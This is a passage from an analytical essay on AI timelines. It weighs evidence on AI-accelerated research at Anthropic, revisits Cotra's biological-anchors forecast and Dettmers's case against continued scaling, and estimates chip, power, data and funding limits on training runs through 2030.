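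There are good reasons to think the employees are also overestimating. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The effect has since become harder to measure. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they couldn't reliably record how long a task takes someone who runs several agents at once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

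Estimates also depend on what people mean by "productive". In a survey by METR (2026) the same month, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The difference would make sense if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before. A chart that used to take a day and now takes ten minutes counts as a huge gain in speed, even if nobody would have spent a day on it.

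Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have each technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Its author considered a gain that large very unlikely, and would have radically shortened his timelines if he had believed it. A twelvefold gain by this definition is even harder to believe, so the employees probably meant something narrower.

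Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put that figure into several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. The reasoning is that a company would have no use for eight times as much code if the rest of its research hadn't grown too. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when agents write most of it, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The estimate is also for individual researchers, whose output can double without doubling the whole company's pace if they are all waiting for the same chips.

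### Other explanations for the acceleration

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have already proved, so it can improve faster than the leaders without any help from AI. Suppose the best models gain ten points a year on some index, and a company that starts the year five points behind catches up by the end. It has gained 15 points, 50% more than the leaders, though the frontier has moved no faster than before. This effect ends once the company has caught up, so if Anthropic's index keeps rising at the new rate now that the company is among the leaders, Naam's explanation will fail.

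METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits Naam's account, since one company catching up should affect the combined trend less. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own scores the better guide. Outsiders can't tell which is right. Lorica (2026) reports the same range of estimates in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and still considers METR's central finding significant.

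Higher spending is another possible explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much AI contributed. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute, because Anthropic could also have spent more on staff, data or experiments. METR saw figures for headcount and for computing power in several areas, so it could allow for some of this, but the public can't see how it did so. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its chips between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

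The index could mislead in either direction. Its tasks are mostly easy to check, and Anthropic's models now score so highly on many of its benchmarks that there is little room to measure further gains. Yet METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, cites evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

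METR's time horizon provides a rough check, and it shows no doubling in the pace of progress. The doubling time METR reported in November was no shorter than the one it calculated in January. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between and the figure describes the whole industry, not just Anthropic. Still, if AI had doubled the speed of progress everywhere, the change would probably show up in the time horizon.

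Some well-informed people still changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026, wrote that he had been "seriously wrong". Alan Chan of GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, thinks the report should make sceptics reconsider. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn found it close to what many in the field had expected, if slightly faster. On the public evidence, AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic noticeably, and a factor between 1.3 and 2 fits most of the estimates. It is much less certain whether this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

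Even a constant speed-up makes a large difference to a forecast. A milestone four years away at the old pace would take 2.1 years if progress were 1.9 times as fast, 2.9 years at 1.4 times and 3.6 years at 1.1 times. These factors apply only to a trend measured before the acceleration began. Companies built the newest models with considerable help from AI, so a trend that includes them already reflects part of the speed-up, and multiplying it by 1.9 would count that part twice.

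## How much computation would human-level AI need, and can chips deliver it?

Forecasters can also set aside trends in ability and estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, then work out when someone could afford it. The best-known attempt is Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by the early 2050s. To count as transformative, an AI had to be able to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable.

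### From brains to operations

The human brain is the only general intelligence we know of, so Cotra took it as her starting point. She assumed it does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, who had studied the question for Open Philanthropy, thought anything from 10^13 to 10^17 might be right.

Estimating the computation needed for training also requires a guess about how an AI would learn. It might need as much computation as one brain performs while growing up, which is 10^24 operations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training might instead have to repeat the work of evolution. About 10^21 animals, nearly all of them tiny worms, each performing 10^4 operations a second for a billion years, would have performed about 3 × 10^41 operations.

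Cotra put most weight on guesses in between, in which developers train a network about as powerful as a brain with ordinary methods:

C = F × H × N

F is the computation the network does per second, H is the number of seconds it must run before it gets feedback, and N is the number of examples it needs. If F is 10^15 and N is 10^14, a round number invented for illustration, multiplying the three gives 10^29 when feedback comes after a second, 4 × 10^32 after an hour and 3 × 10^36 after a year. Cotra used three versions of this calculation with different feedback times, and based a sixth estimate on the amount of information in the human genome. Epoch AI explains that she divided 90% of her probability among the six estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

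Companies get closer to the requirement as chips get cheaper, spending rises and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. If together these multiply effective compute by g each year, the wait in years is the number of orders of magnitude remaining divided by log₁₀ g. The table starts from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 operations in 2020, and assumes steady growth.

| Operations needed, with 2020 methods | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
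|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10^35 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own model gave later dates than the slow column for the same requirement, because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years.

### The parameter that was wrong

The two growth rates in the table come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Cotra expected about 3.6-fold growth a year, as did Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. Epoch AI's later data put the rate at 10.7-fold. Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices, and she made only a small error by ignoring the lengthening of training runs. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, where she assumed that better methods would make computation 1.3 times as productive each year, while the later estimate was 3.0. On a logarithmic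 scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates.

Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. She then lowered the rate because she thought researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. About a third of the error came from that adjustment and the rest from the paper's estimate. AlexNet's task was easy by then, so it left less room for improvement than tasks at the frontier.

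| Version of the model | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2053 |
| Davidson, 2023, adding AI's help with AI research | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates | 2030 |

Correcting the growth rates therefore moved the date 13 years earlier, and Davidson's feedback loop accounted for the other ten. Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late, but AGI hasn't arrived, so he can only be comparing it with other people's forecasts. If her milestone is an economy growing by 20–30% a year, 2053 could still be about right.

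Cotra's calculation covered brains, worms and chip prices, but its date depended largely on her estimate of algorithmic progress. She acknowledged, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The blogger nostalgebraist pointed to this passage soon afterwards and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn also noted that the model treated algorithmic progress as a single value, when a range would have shown how much depended on it.

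The corrected model has the same weakness. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Varying only the halving time within that interval moves the date in the middle row of the fast column between 2029 and 2035.

Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*, and its bounds have held up better than its estimated date for AGI. The lower bound is the computation a brain does in 32 years. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations, some twenty times that amount, and didn't produce AGI. The upper bound makes it hard to argue that AGI must be centuries away, unless evolution is a misleading guide or growth in computation stops.

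### Why Dettmers thinks the growth will stop

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks it will stop soon. He is well known for methods that let large models run on cheap hardware, and in December 2025 he published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (He later disclosed that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text, working from his dictation.)

His argument starts with the work a chip must do to move numbers to where it combines them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but improve data movement less, so memory now takes up nearly all of a chip's area. Manufacturers could fit far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but the memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

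Memory speed can limit how much of an AI chip's computing power gets used. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, according to Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations*. It must therefore do about 590 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. When a model writes an answer for one user, it uses each 8-bit weight for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so those units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving 100 users at once lets the chip use each weight it fetches 100 times, which keeps those units busy about a third of the time. The G80, an Nvidia chip from 2006, needed only 4.5 operations per byte to stay busy, according to Parallel Programmer.

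Dettmers next argues that chip designers have relied on gains they can make only once. They moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and then 4, and added special circuits for multiplying matrices. According to research cited by Hyperbolic, a company that rents out chips, 16-bit matrix circuits brought about an eightfold gain. There is little room to go below four bits, where Dettmers expects every saving to make something else worse.

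He also exaggerates when he claims that GPUs, the chips used for AI, "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Nvidia's V100, a leading chip that year, did about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, drew 300 watts and cost roughly $10,000. The later H100 does about 990 trillion at the same precision, draws 700 watts and has sold for roughly $30,000. Speed rose eightfold, but speed per dollar rose only 2.6-fold and speed per watt 3.4-fold. Memory bandwidth rose 3.7-fold. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) likewise finds that better performance has generally come with higher prices and energy use.

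Finally, Dettmers argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. While chips kept getting cheaper, companies could pay for this growth without spending much more, but now their spending must grow exponentially too. Dettmers concludes that "we have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Like Cotra's, this argument depends on algorithmic progress. If each year researchers find methods that need a third as much computation as the previous year's, effective computation can grow exponentially without more or better chips. Dettmers answers that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is "close to physically optimal", but he doesn't measure how close. In the same essay, he praises small Chinese companies for reaching frontier performance with few resources, which is in tension with his argument that there is little left to gain from better methods.

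### How much is left in the chips?

Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, replied that developers waste most of the capacity they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that large training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's theoretical capacity, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu leads the team that writes low-level chip software at Together AI, which sells computing power, so he has a professional interest in the claim being true.

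The 20% is easy to check for DeepSeek-V3, one of his examples. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens required 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used about 2.66 million chip-hours. In that time, its chips could in theory have done 1.9 × 10^25 operations with 8-bit numbers, so utilisation was 17%. Measured against 16-bit capacity, it was 35%. DeepSeek mixed the two precisions, so some of the capacity that Fu counts as wasted could not have been used.

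Better software can recover a lot of lost performance. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* cites a 110-fold rise in output per chip within 26 days for a new DeepSeek model running on one of AMD's chips. But gains that large mostly reflect how poor the first version of the software was, and nobody can repeat them every month.

Fu also argued that released models reflect old hardware, because a company has to install chips, train a model on them and test it before releasing it. Much larger clusters of newer chips were still on the way when he wrote. In September 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 were coming next, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

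The next table compares how much each route could still add. The last column shows how long effective compute would take to grow by the same factor if it increased 10.7-fold each year.

| Route | Gain | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Raise training utilisation from 20% to 40% | 2 times | 3.5 months |
| Raise it to 100%, which nobody can do | 5 times | 8 months |
| Go from 8-bit to 4-bit training | At most 2 times | 3.5 months |
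| Use 400,000 chips instead of 100,000 | 4 times | 7 months |
| Four years of cheaper chips, at the older trend | 3.3 times | 6 months |
| Four years of better algorithms, at 3 times a year | 81 times | 22 months |

Perfect utilisation and 4-bit training would together increase usable computation tenfold, equivalent to about one year of growth at the recent pace. Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but it fits within Dettmers's "one, maybe two more years". Some of that gain has already been used, since SemiAnalysis mostly tested DeepSeek's V4 with weights partly in 4-bit form.

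Dettmers exaggerates how much depends on better chips. On the figures Hyperbolic cites, computation per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, or grew 1.35-fold a year. If that growth stopped and everything else continued, effective compute would grow eightfold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and a milestone now four years away would take 4.6 years. If spending and training runs also stopped growing, and only algorithms kept improving, it would take 8.6 years. It might take longer, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

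### Dettmers's forecast after a year

Dettmers thought that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau, and that the improvements from scaling in 2025 had been unimpressive. Over the following year, FrontierMath scores more than doubled and METR's time horizon kept growing, which counts against that view. He expected scaling to last "one, maybe two" more years, and after the first, progress has not visibly stopped.

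The two-year version of Dettmers's prediction of a plateau can't be judged until December 2027. The extra chips will probably arrive in time to test it, since SemiAnalysis (2026) describes the data-centre build-out for 2027 as "largely locked in". The 2026 results are weaker evidence about scaling than they look, because companies also changed their training methods and had models use more computation per answer while adding chips. Dettmers could therefore be right that increasing size alone now brings smaller gains, even if he was wrong to expect a plateau.

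Dettmers had already predicted an early limit as a PhD student, when he wrote that computers would reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years", leaving room for perhaps a hundredfold improvement in capability. Critics of short timelines rightly complain when believers keep moving the date of AGI, and moving the date when computers will reach physical limits deserves the same criticism.

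Dettmers's separate claim that "AGI will never happen" rests partly on his definition of AGI. He requires it to do physical work too, so an AI that did every office job would not qualify. He argues that robots learn too slowly because real-world data is expensive. He still considers AI useful, and when he debated Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he advised using agents to avoid being left behind.

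### Hard limits and present designs

Some limits would hold for any computer. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 at full speed uses about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules per 8-bit operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a round figure for illustration, the chip uses roughly 100,000 times the minimum energy, so Landauer's principle won't limit chips this decade.

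Present chip designs will reach their limit much sooner. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the standard type of silicon chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than it was then. That limit isn't close either, but going past it would take a different technology.

The brain shows that computation can be more efficient than on today's chips, though how much more is unclear. Dettmers wrote that the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has a density of computation many orders of magnitude beyond any classical computer we could design. But if the brain does 10^15 operations a second, as Cotra assumed, an H100 already does twice as many and is only about 18 times less energy-efficient. Dettmers's claim can be right only if the brain does far more computation than Cotra assumed, in which case her estimates of what AGI needs are also too low.

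Signal delay is another hard limit, since light in a glass fibre takes five milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres. But one step of a large training run can take several seconds, so the delay adds little time if two distant data centres synchronise once per step. The amount of data is more of a problem. Sending a trillion 16-bit numbers over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds. A hundred such links would cut that to 0.16 seconds, so bandwidth between sites depends largely on how much is spent on links.

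Inside a data centre, bandwidth depends partly on the geometry of the chips. Doubling a chip's length and width gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for connections, though designers can stack memory on top or send signals through the chip's face. Developers can also design models to work within limited bandwidth. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. Each token passes through only a small part of the model, which reduces the computation, and the training software overlaps communication with arithmetic. Memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each chip generation, but SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory latency, the access delay within the chip, "has not improved at all".

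In 2024, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph made a better-quantified case that training runs will hit a limit. Training proceeds in steps, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. A company can use more chips by processing more examples per step, but beyond some point the extra examples teach the model little. If it instead divides the same examples among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic and spends more of its time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that moving data would start to seriously reduce chip utilisation in three-month runs above about 10^28 operations, and that runs above about 10^31 would be infeasible.

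If OpenAI trained Astra for three months at 20% of its chips' 8-bit capacity, the run took roughly 8 × 10^26 operations. If physical computation keeps growing 3.6 times a year, as it has recently, the largest runs would reach 10^28 in 2028 and 10^31 in 2034. Dettmers may therefore be only about a year early in predicting when scaling gets harder, though at 10^28 scaling would become less efficient rather than stop. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also thought that larger batches or differently shaped models might allow much bigger runs. Reinforcement learning should be less affected, because thousands of copies of a model can practise separately and exchange data only occasionally.

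## Can chips, power, data and money grow fast enough?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get if a company had all the chips it wanted. In practice, someone has to make the chips, find electricity for them, gather training data and pay for it all. Any forecast that relies on growing training compute implies a number of chips, megawatts and dollars by a certain date, so we can check whether they are likely to be available by then. Epoch AI does most of the public tracking of these quantities, using satellite images, building permits and company accounts.

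### Multiplying out a training run

Four quantities determine the size of a run:

C = N × P × U × T

N is the number of chips, P is how many operations each can do per second, U is utilisation (the share of that capacity the run uses) and T is the time in seconds.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 4 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts once cooling and networking are included, so Meta needed up to 27 megawatts (MW).

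Today's sites are much larger. In the spring of 2026, Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts (GW), and had cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. Here is what Anthropic could have done with the whole site in 100 days at 40% utilisation:

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operations per second, at full capacity | 7 × 10^20 |
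| Operations in 100 days | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Electricity, at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $230 million |
| Share of the building cost, if the hardware lasts four years | $2.4 billion |

The electricity costs a tenth as much as the hardware, so a company short of power can usually afford more. But it has to wait for someone to generate and connect it.

### What the trend requires

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. From there, the largest training run would reach 2 × 10^29 operations in late 2028 at fivefold annual growth, or in mid-2029 at fourfold.

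The 2024 study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That would exceed the computation used to train GPT-4 by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. The study estimated each limit separately and counted all chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
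|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, again concluded that growth could continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

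A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations could be feasible by 2030 without being feasible in 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If Meta used all of it for 300 days with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and reached 40% utilisation, it could do 7.7 × 10^28 operations. The run would need nearly three such sites working on nothing else for ten months, or six if utilisation were closer to the 17% that DeepSeek managed in 8-bit arithmetic. The trend could still reach its target in late 2028, but only if almost everything went right.

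The trend may also have slowed already. A rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training run is 8 × 10^26 operations, assuming three months on 100,000 chips. That is less than a fifth of what fivefold annual growth from Grok 3 would imply by the summer of 2026. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, and the run could have been longer or used more chips. But companies also have new uses for their chips, such as serving customers and running research agents, so the largest training run no longer has priority.

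### Chips and memory

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

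If the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. The 2024 study estimated that the world would need that many for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, assuming one company could get a fifth of the chips.

Advanced packaging and memory production limited the output of AI chips when Epoch AI did the study. In advanced packaging, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins a processor to stacks of memory. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and memory makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. From plans like these, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips made would grow by 30–100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together those rates imply that computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, so the actual 2.5-fold growth is in the upper half of the range.

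A chip supply that grows 2.5-fold a year can't by itself support a largest training run that grows fivefold. The run can outgrow the supply if it takes a bigger share of the world's chips, lasts longer or uses less precise arithmetic, but each of these has a limit. Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, had 1.475 million H100-equivalents in November by Epoch AI's count, or about 4% of the world's stock if that stock is near 37 million. If the run relied only on a bigger share, that share would have to double every year. Starting from 4%, it would reach 26% in mid-2029. The study's central estimate was that one run could take at most 26%, so from then on the run could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

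The leading laboratories could take more chips from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But serving their customers requires the same chips, and demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Better software helps meet some of that demand. In a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

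### Power

The largest site had a capacity of 946 MW in September 2026, slightly more than San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the power needs of the leading clusters were doubling every year, and at that rate the largest would need 9 GW in 2030. Doubling every year from 946 MW would bring the largest site to 15 GW by September 2030, more than New York City's peak use of 11 GW.

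The record has been growing faster than that. It has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace it would reach 26 GW by September 2030. Construction plans fall short of both rates. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Yearly doubling would require 3 GW by then. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Construction may not have started yet on the site that sets the record in late 2028.

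Total capacity has grown faster than projected in the 2024 study. Its central projection was that North American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW by 2030. On that path, capacity would pass 9 GW in late 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks, most of them American, have 15.7 GW, and they probably hold only about half of the world's AI computing power.

Developers beat the projection even though the grid expands slowly. In 2024, connecting a new power plant to the American grid took an average of five years, building a transmission line took about ten, and getting a large transformer took up to two. Building a gas or solar plant took less than two years, so developers that generate their own power can avoid the longest waits. Uptime Intelligence (2026) found that the largest data centres proposed in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the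 grid. The wait then shifts to gas turbines, whose makers had sold most of their output several years ahead by the end of 2025.

Money is a smaller obstacle here. Epoch AI calculated that if AI companies paid for all the gas plants they needed, their hardware costs would rise by about 20%, or by 40% in 2030, when each dollar's worth of chips will draw more power.

The harder problem is the pace of building. If computing power grows 2.5-fold and chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, the demand for power roughly doubles annually. The tracked sites would then need about 16 GW of new capacity in 2027, 31 GW in 2028 and 63 GW in 2029. The best precedent is the US gas boom from 2000 to 2010, when the country added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year. The tracked sites would need more than that every year from 2028.

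### Running out of text

At six operations per parameter for each token, a run that uses D tokens in all and k tokens per parameter takes

C = 6 × D² / k

operations. The usual value of k has been 20, from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, points out that the right value is now much higher. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, cites research on models that use only a small part of themselves for each token, as DeepSeek's do. These models need less computation to reach a given quality but more text. He estimates 120 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses an eighth of itself at a time, and 240 for one that uses a thirty-second.

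| Size of run | k = 20 | k = 120 | k = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 | 115 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text. Much of it is junk, and the makers of one well-known dataset threw away about 85% of what they collected. Filtering the web at that rate would leave 75 trillion tokens. Experiments suggest that repeating text up to five times is almost as good as having new text, and that up to 15 repetitions are of some use, which gives the equivalent of 375 trillion to about 1,100 trillion tokens. This is enough for the top row but not the bottom one. One commenter on Nesov's essay doubts that even this much would help, because large datasets are already repetitive and a model may learn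 little from descriptions of 10,000 churches that it didn't learn from the first few.

In late 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026, and the press repeated the warning throughout 2023. That date has passed without a visible stall, partly because developers found more usable text than the forecast allowed for. The largest known training sets grew from about 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 40 trillion in 2025.

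Developers also began to make their own data. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can write a thousand solutions to a programming problem and a computer can keep those that pass the tests. Training on such data would roughly double the computation a model needs, according to a guess in the 2024 study, because the old model has to generate the new one's training data. That would set developers back about five months if computation grows fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning needs hardly any new text, only tasks whose results a computer can score. Images and video might triple the total supply of data, though it is unclear how much they teach a model about reasoning.

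The forecasters of 2022 were roughly right that good text is limited, but the shortage didn't stop progress. It may have affected where AI improved most. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning work best in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically, so a shortage of text should hold AI back most in fields where they can't.

### The forecast that the money would run out

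The best-known earlier forecast of a slowdown in computing, Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), was mainly about cost. Published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it started from OpenAI's finding that the computation used to train record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. If that trend continued at the cloud prices of the time, training such a model would cost about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than the annual GDP of the United States by June 2026. Doubling the computation available per dollar every two years would only delay that last point until May 2027.

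Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year, but the pace since 2020 has been about fivefold. If the old trend had continued, the largest model of mid-2025 would have needed several hundred times as much computation as Grok 4, the largest known at the time.

Lohn and Musser were wrong to expect that progress could no longer come mainly from scale and would have to come from better algorithms and models built for particular uses. Growth that slows from elevenfold to fivefold is still very fast, and Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3. Companies were willing to spend billions of dollars on computing, and they solved the problem that Lohn and Musser called arguably the main impediment, congestion between processors. The largest model in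 their paper ran on 4,480 chips, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000. Lohn and Musser also underestimated algorithmic progress, which they judged by AlexNet, as Cotra did.

### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov's version of the cost argument is better because he starts from real training systems and a growth rate that companies have sustained. He calculates that the computing power of the largest system grew about 3.55-fold a year between GPT-4's in 2022 and the one OpenAI was due to have at Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Only 1.4-fold of that came from cheaper computation. The rest came from spending, and he extends the bill as follows:

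| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

He considers the 2028 system "borderline plausible" and thinks nobody will build the 2030 one unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. If spending stops rising, the largest systems will grow only 1.4-fold a year, as computation gets cheaper. They will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at that rate, repeating the increase would take until about 2050.

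His hardware forecast has done well. He expected Abilene to have the equivalent of 1 to 1.25 million H100s in 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates that it has 1.02 million.

But his ceiling on spending looks too low. If hardware lasts four years, a $140 billion system costs about $35 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already spending on computing at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, four times as much as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI, and its annualized revenue was around $65 billion. Much of that computing serves customers, so Anthropic couldn't put all of it into one training run, but the 2028 system now looks affordable. The 2030 system would cost about $190 billion a year, which would require revenue several times today's.

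The companies that build the data centres are closer to their financial limits. Epoch AI found in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing that spending, they must borrow, sell shares or earn more. American investment in AI computing infrastructure had already doubled to 1.4% of GDP. In August, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's finances and concluded that financing is unlikely to stop growth in the near term. That could change quickly if investors lost confidence, as Aschenbrenner's fund learned in July.

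Some replies to *Slowdown After 2028* dispute how severe the slowdown would be. One commenter expects Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov answers that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years. Another commenter prefers to forecast from chip supply, and expects production to grow 1.3-fold and chip speed 1.2-fold each year. Computing power would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

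Nesov also suspected that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. He cited experiments in which a model trained this way did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the same model without this training overtook it somewhere between eight and 400 attempts. He wrote this in the spring of 2025, before companies had expanded this kind of training very far. The proofs of 2026 make it hard to believe that such training can achieve little more in mathematics, but they are weak evidence about work that a computer can't check.

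### Which limit comes first, and what it does to the date

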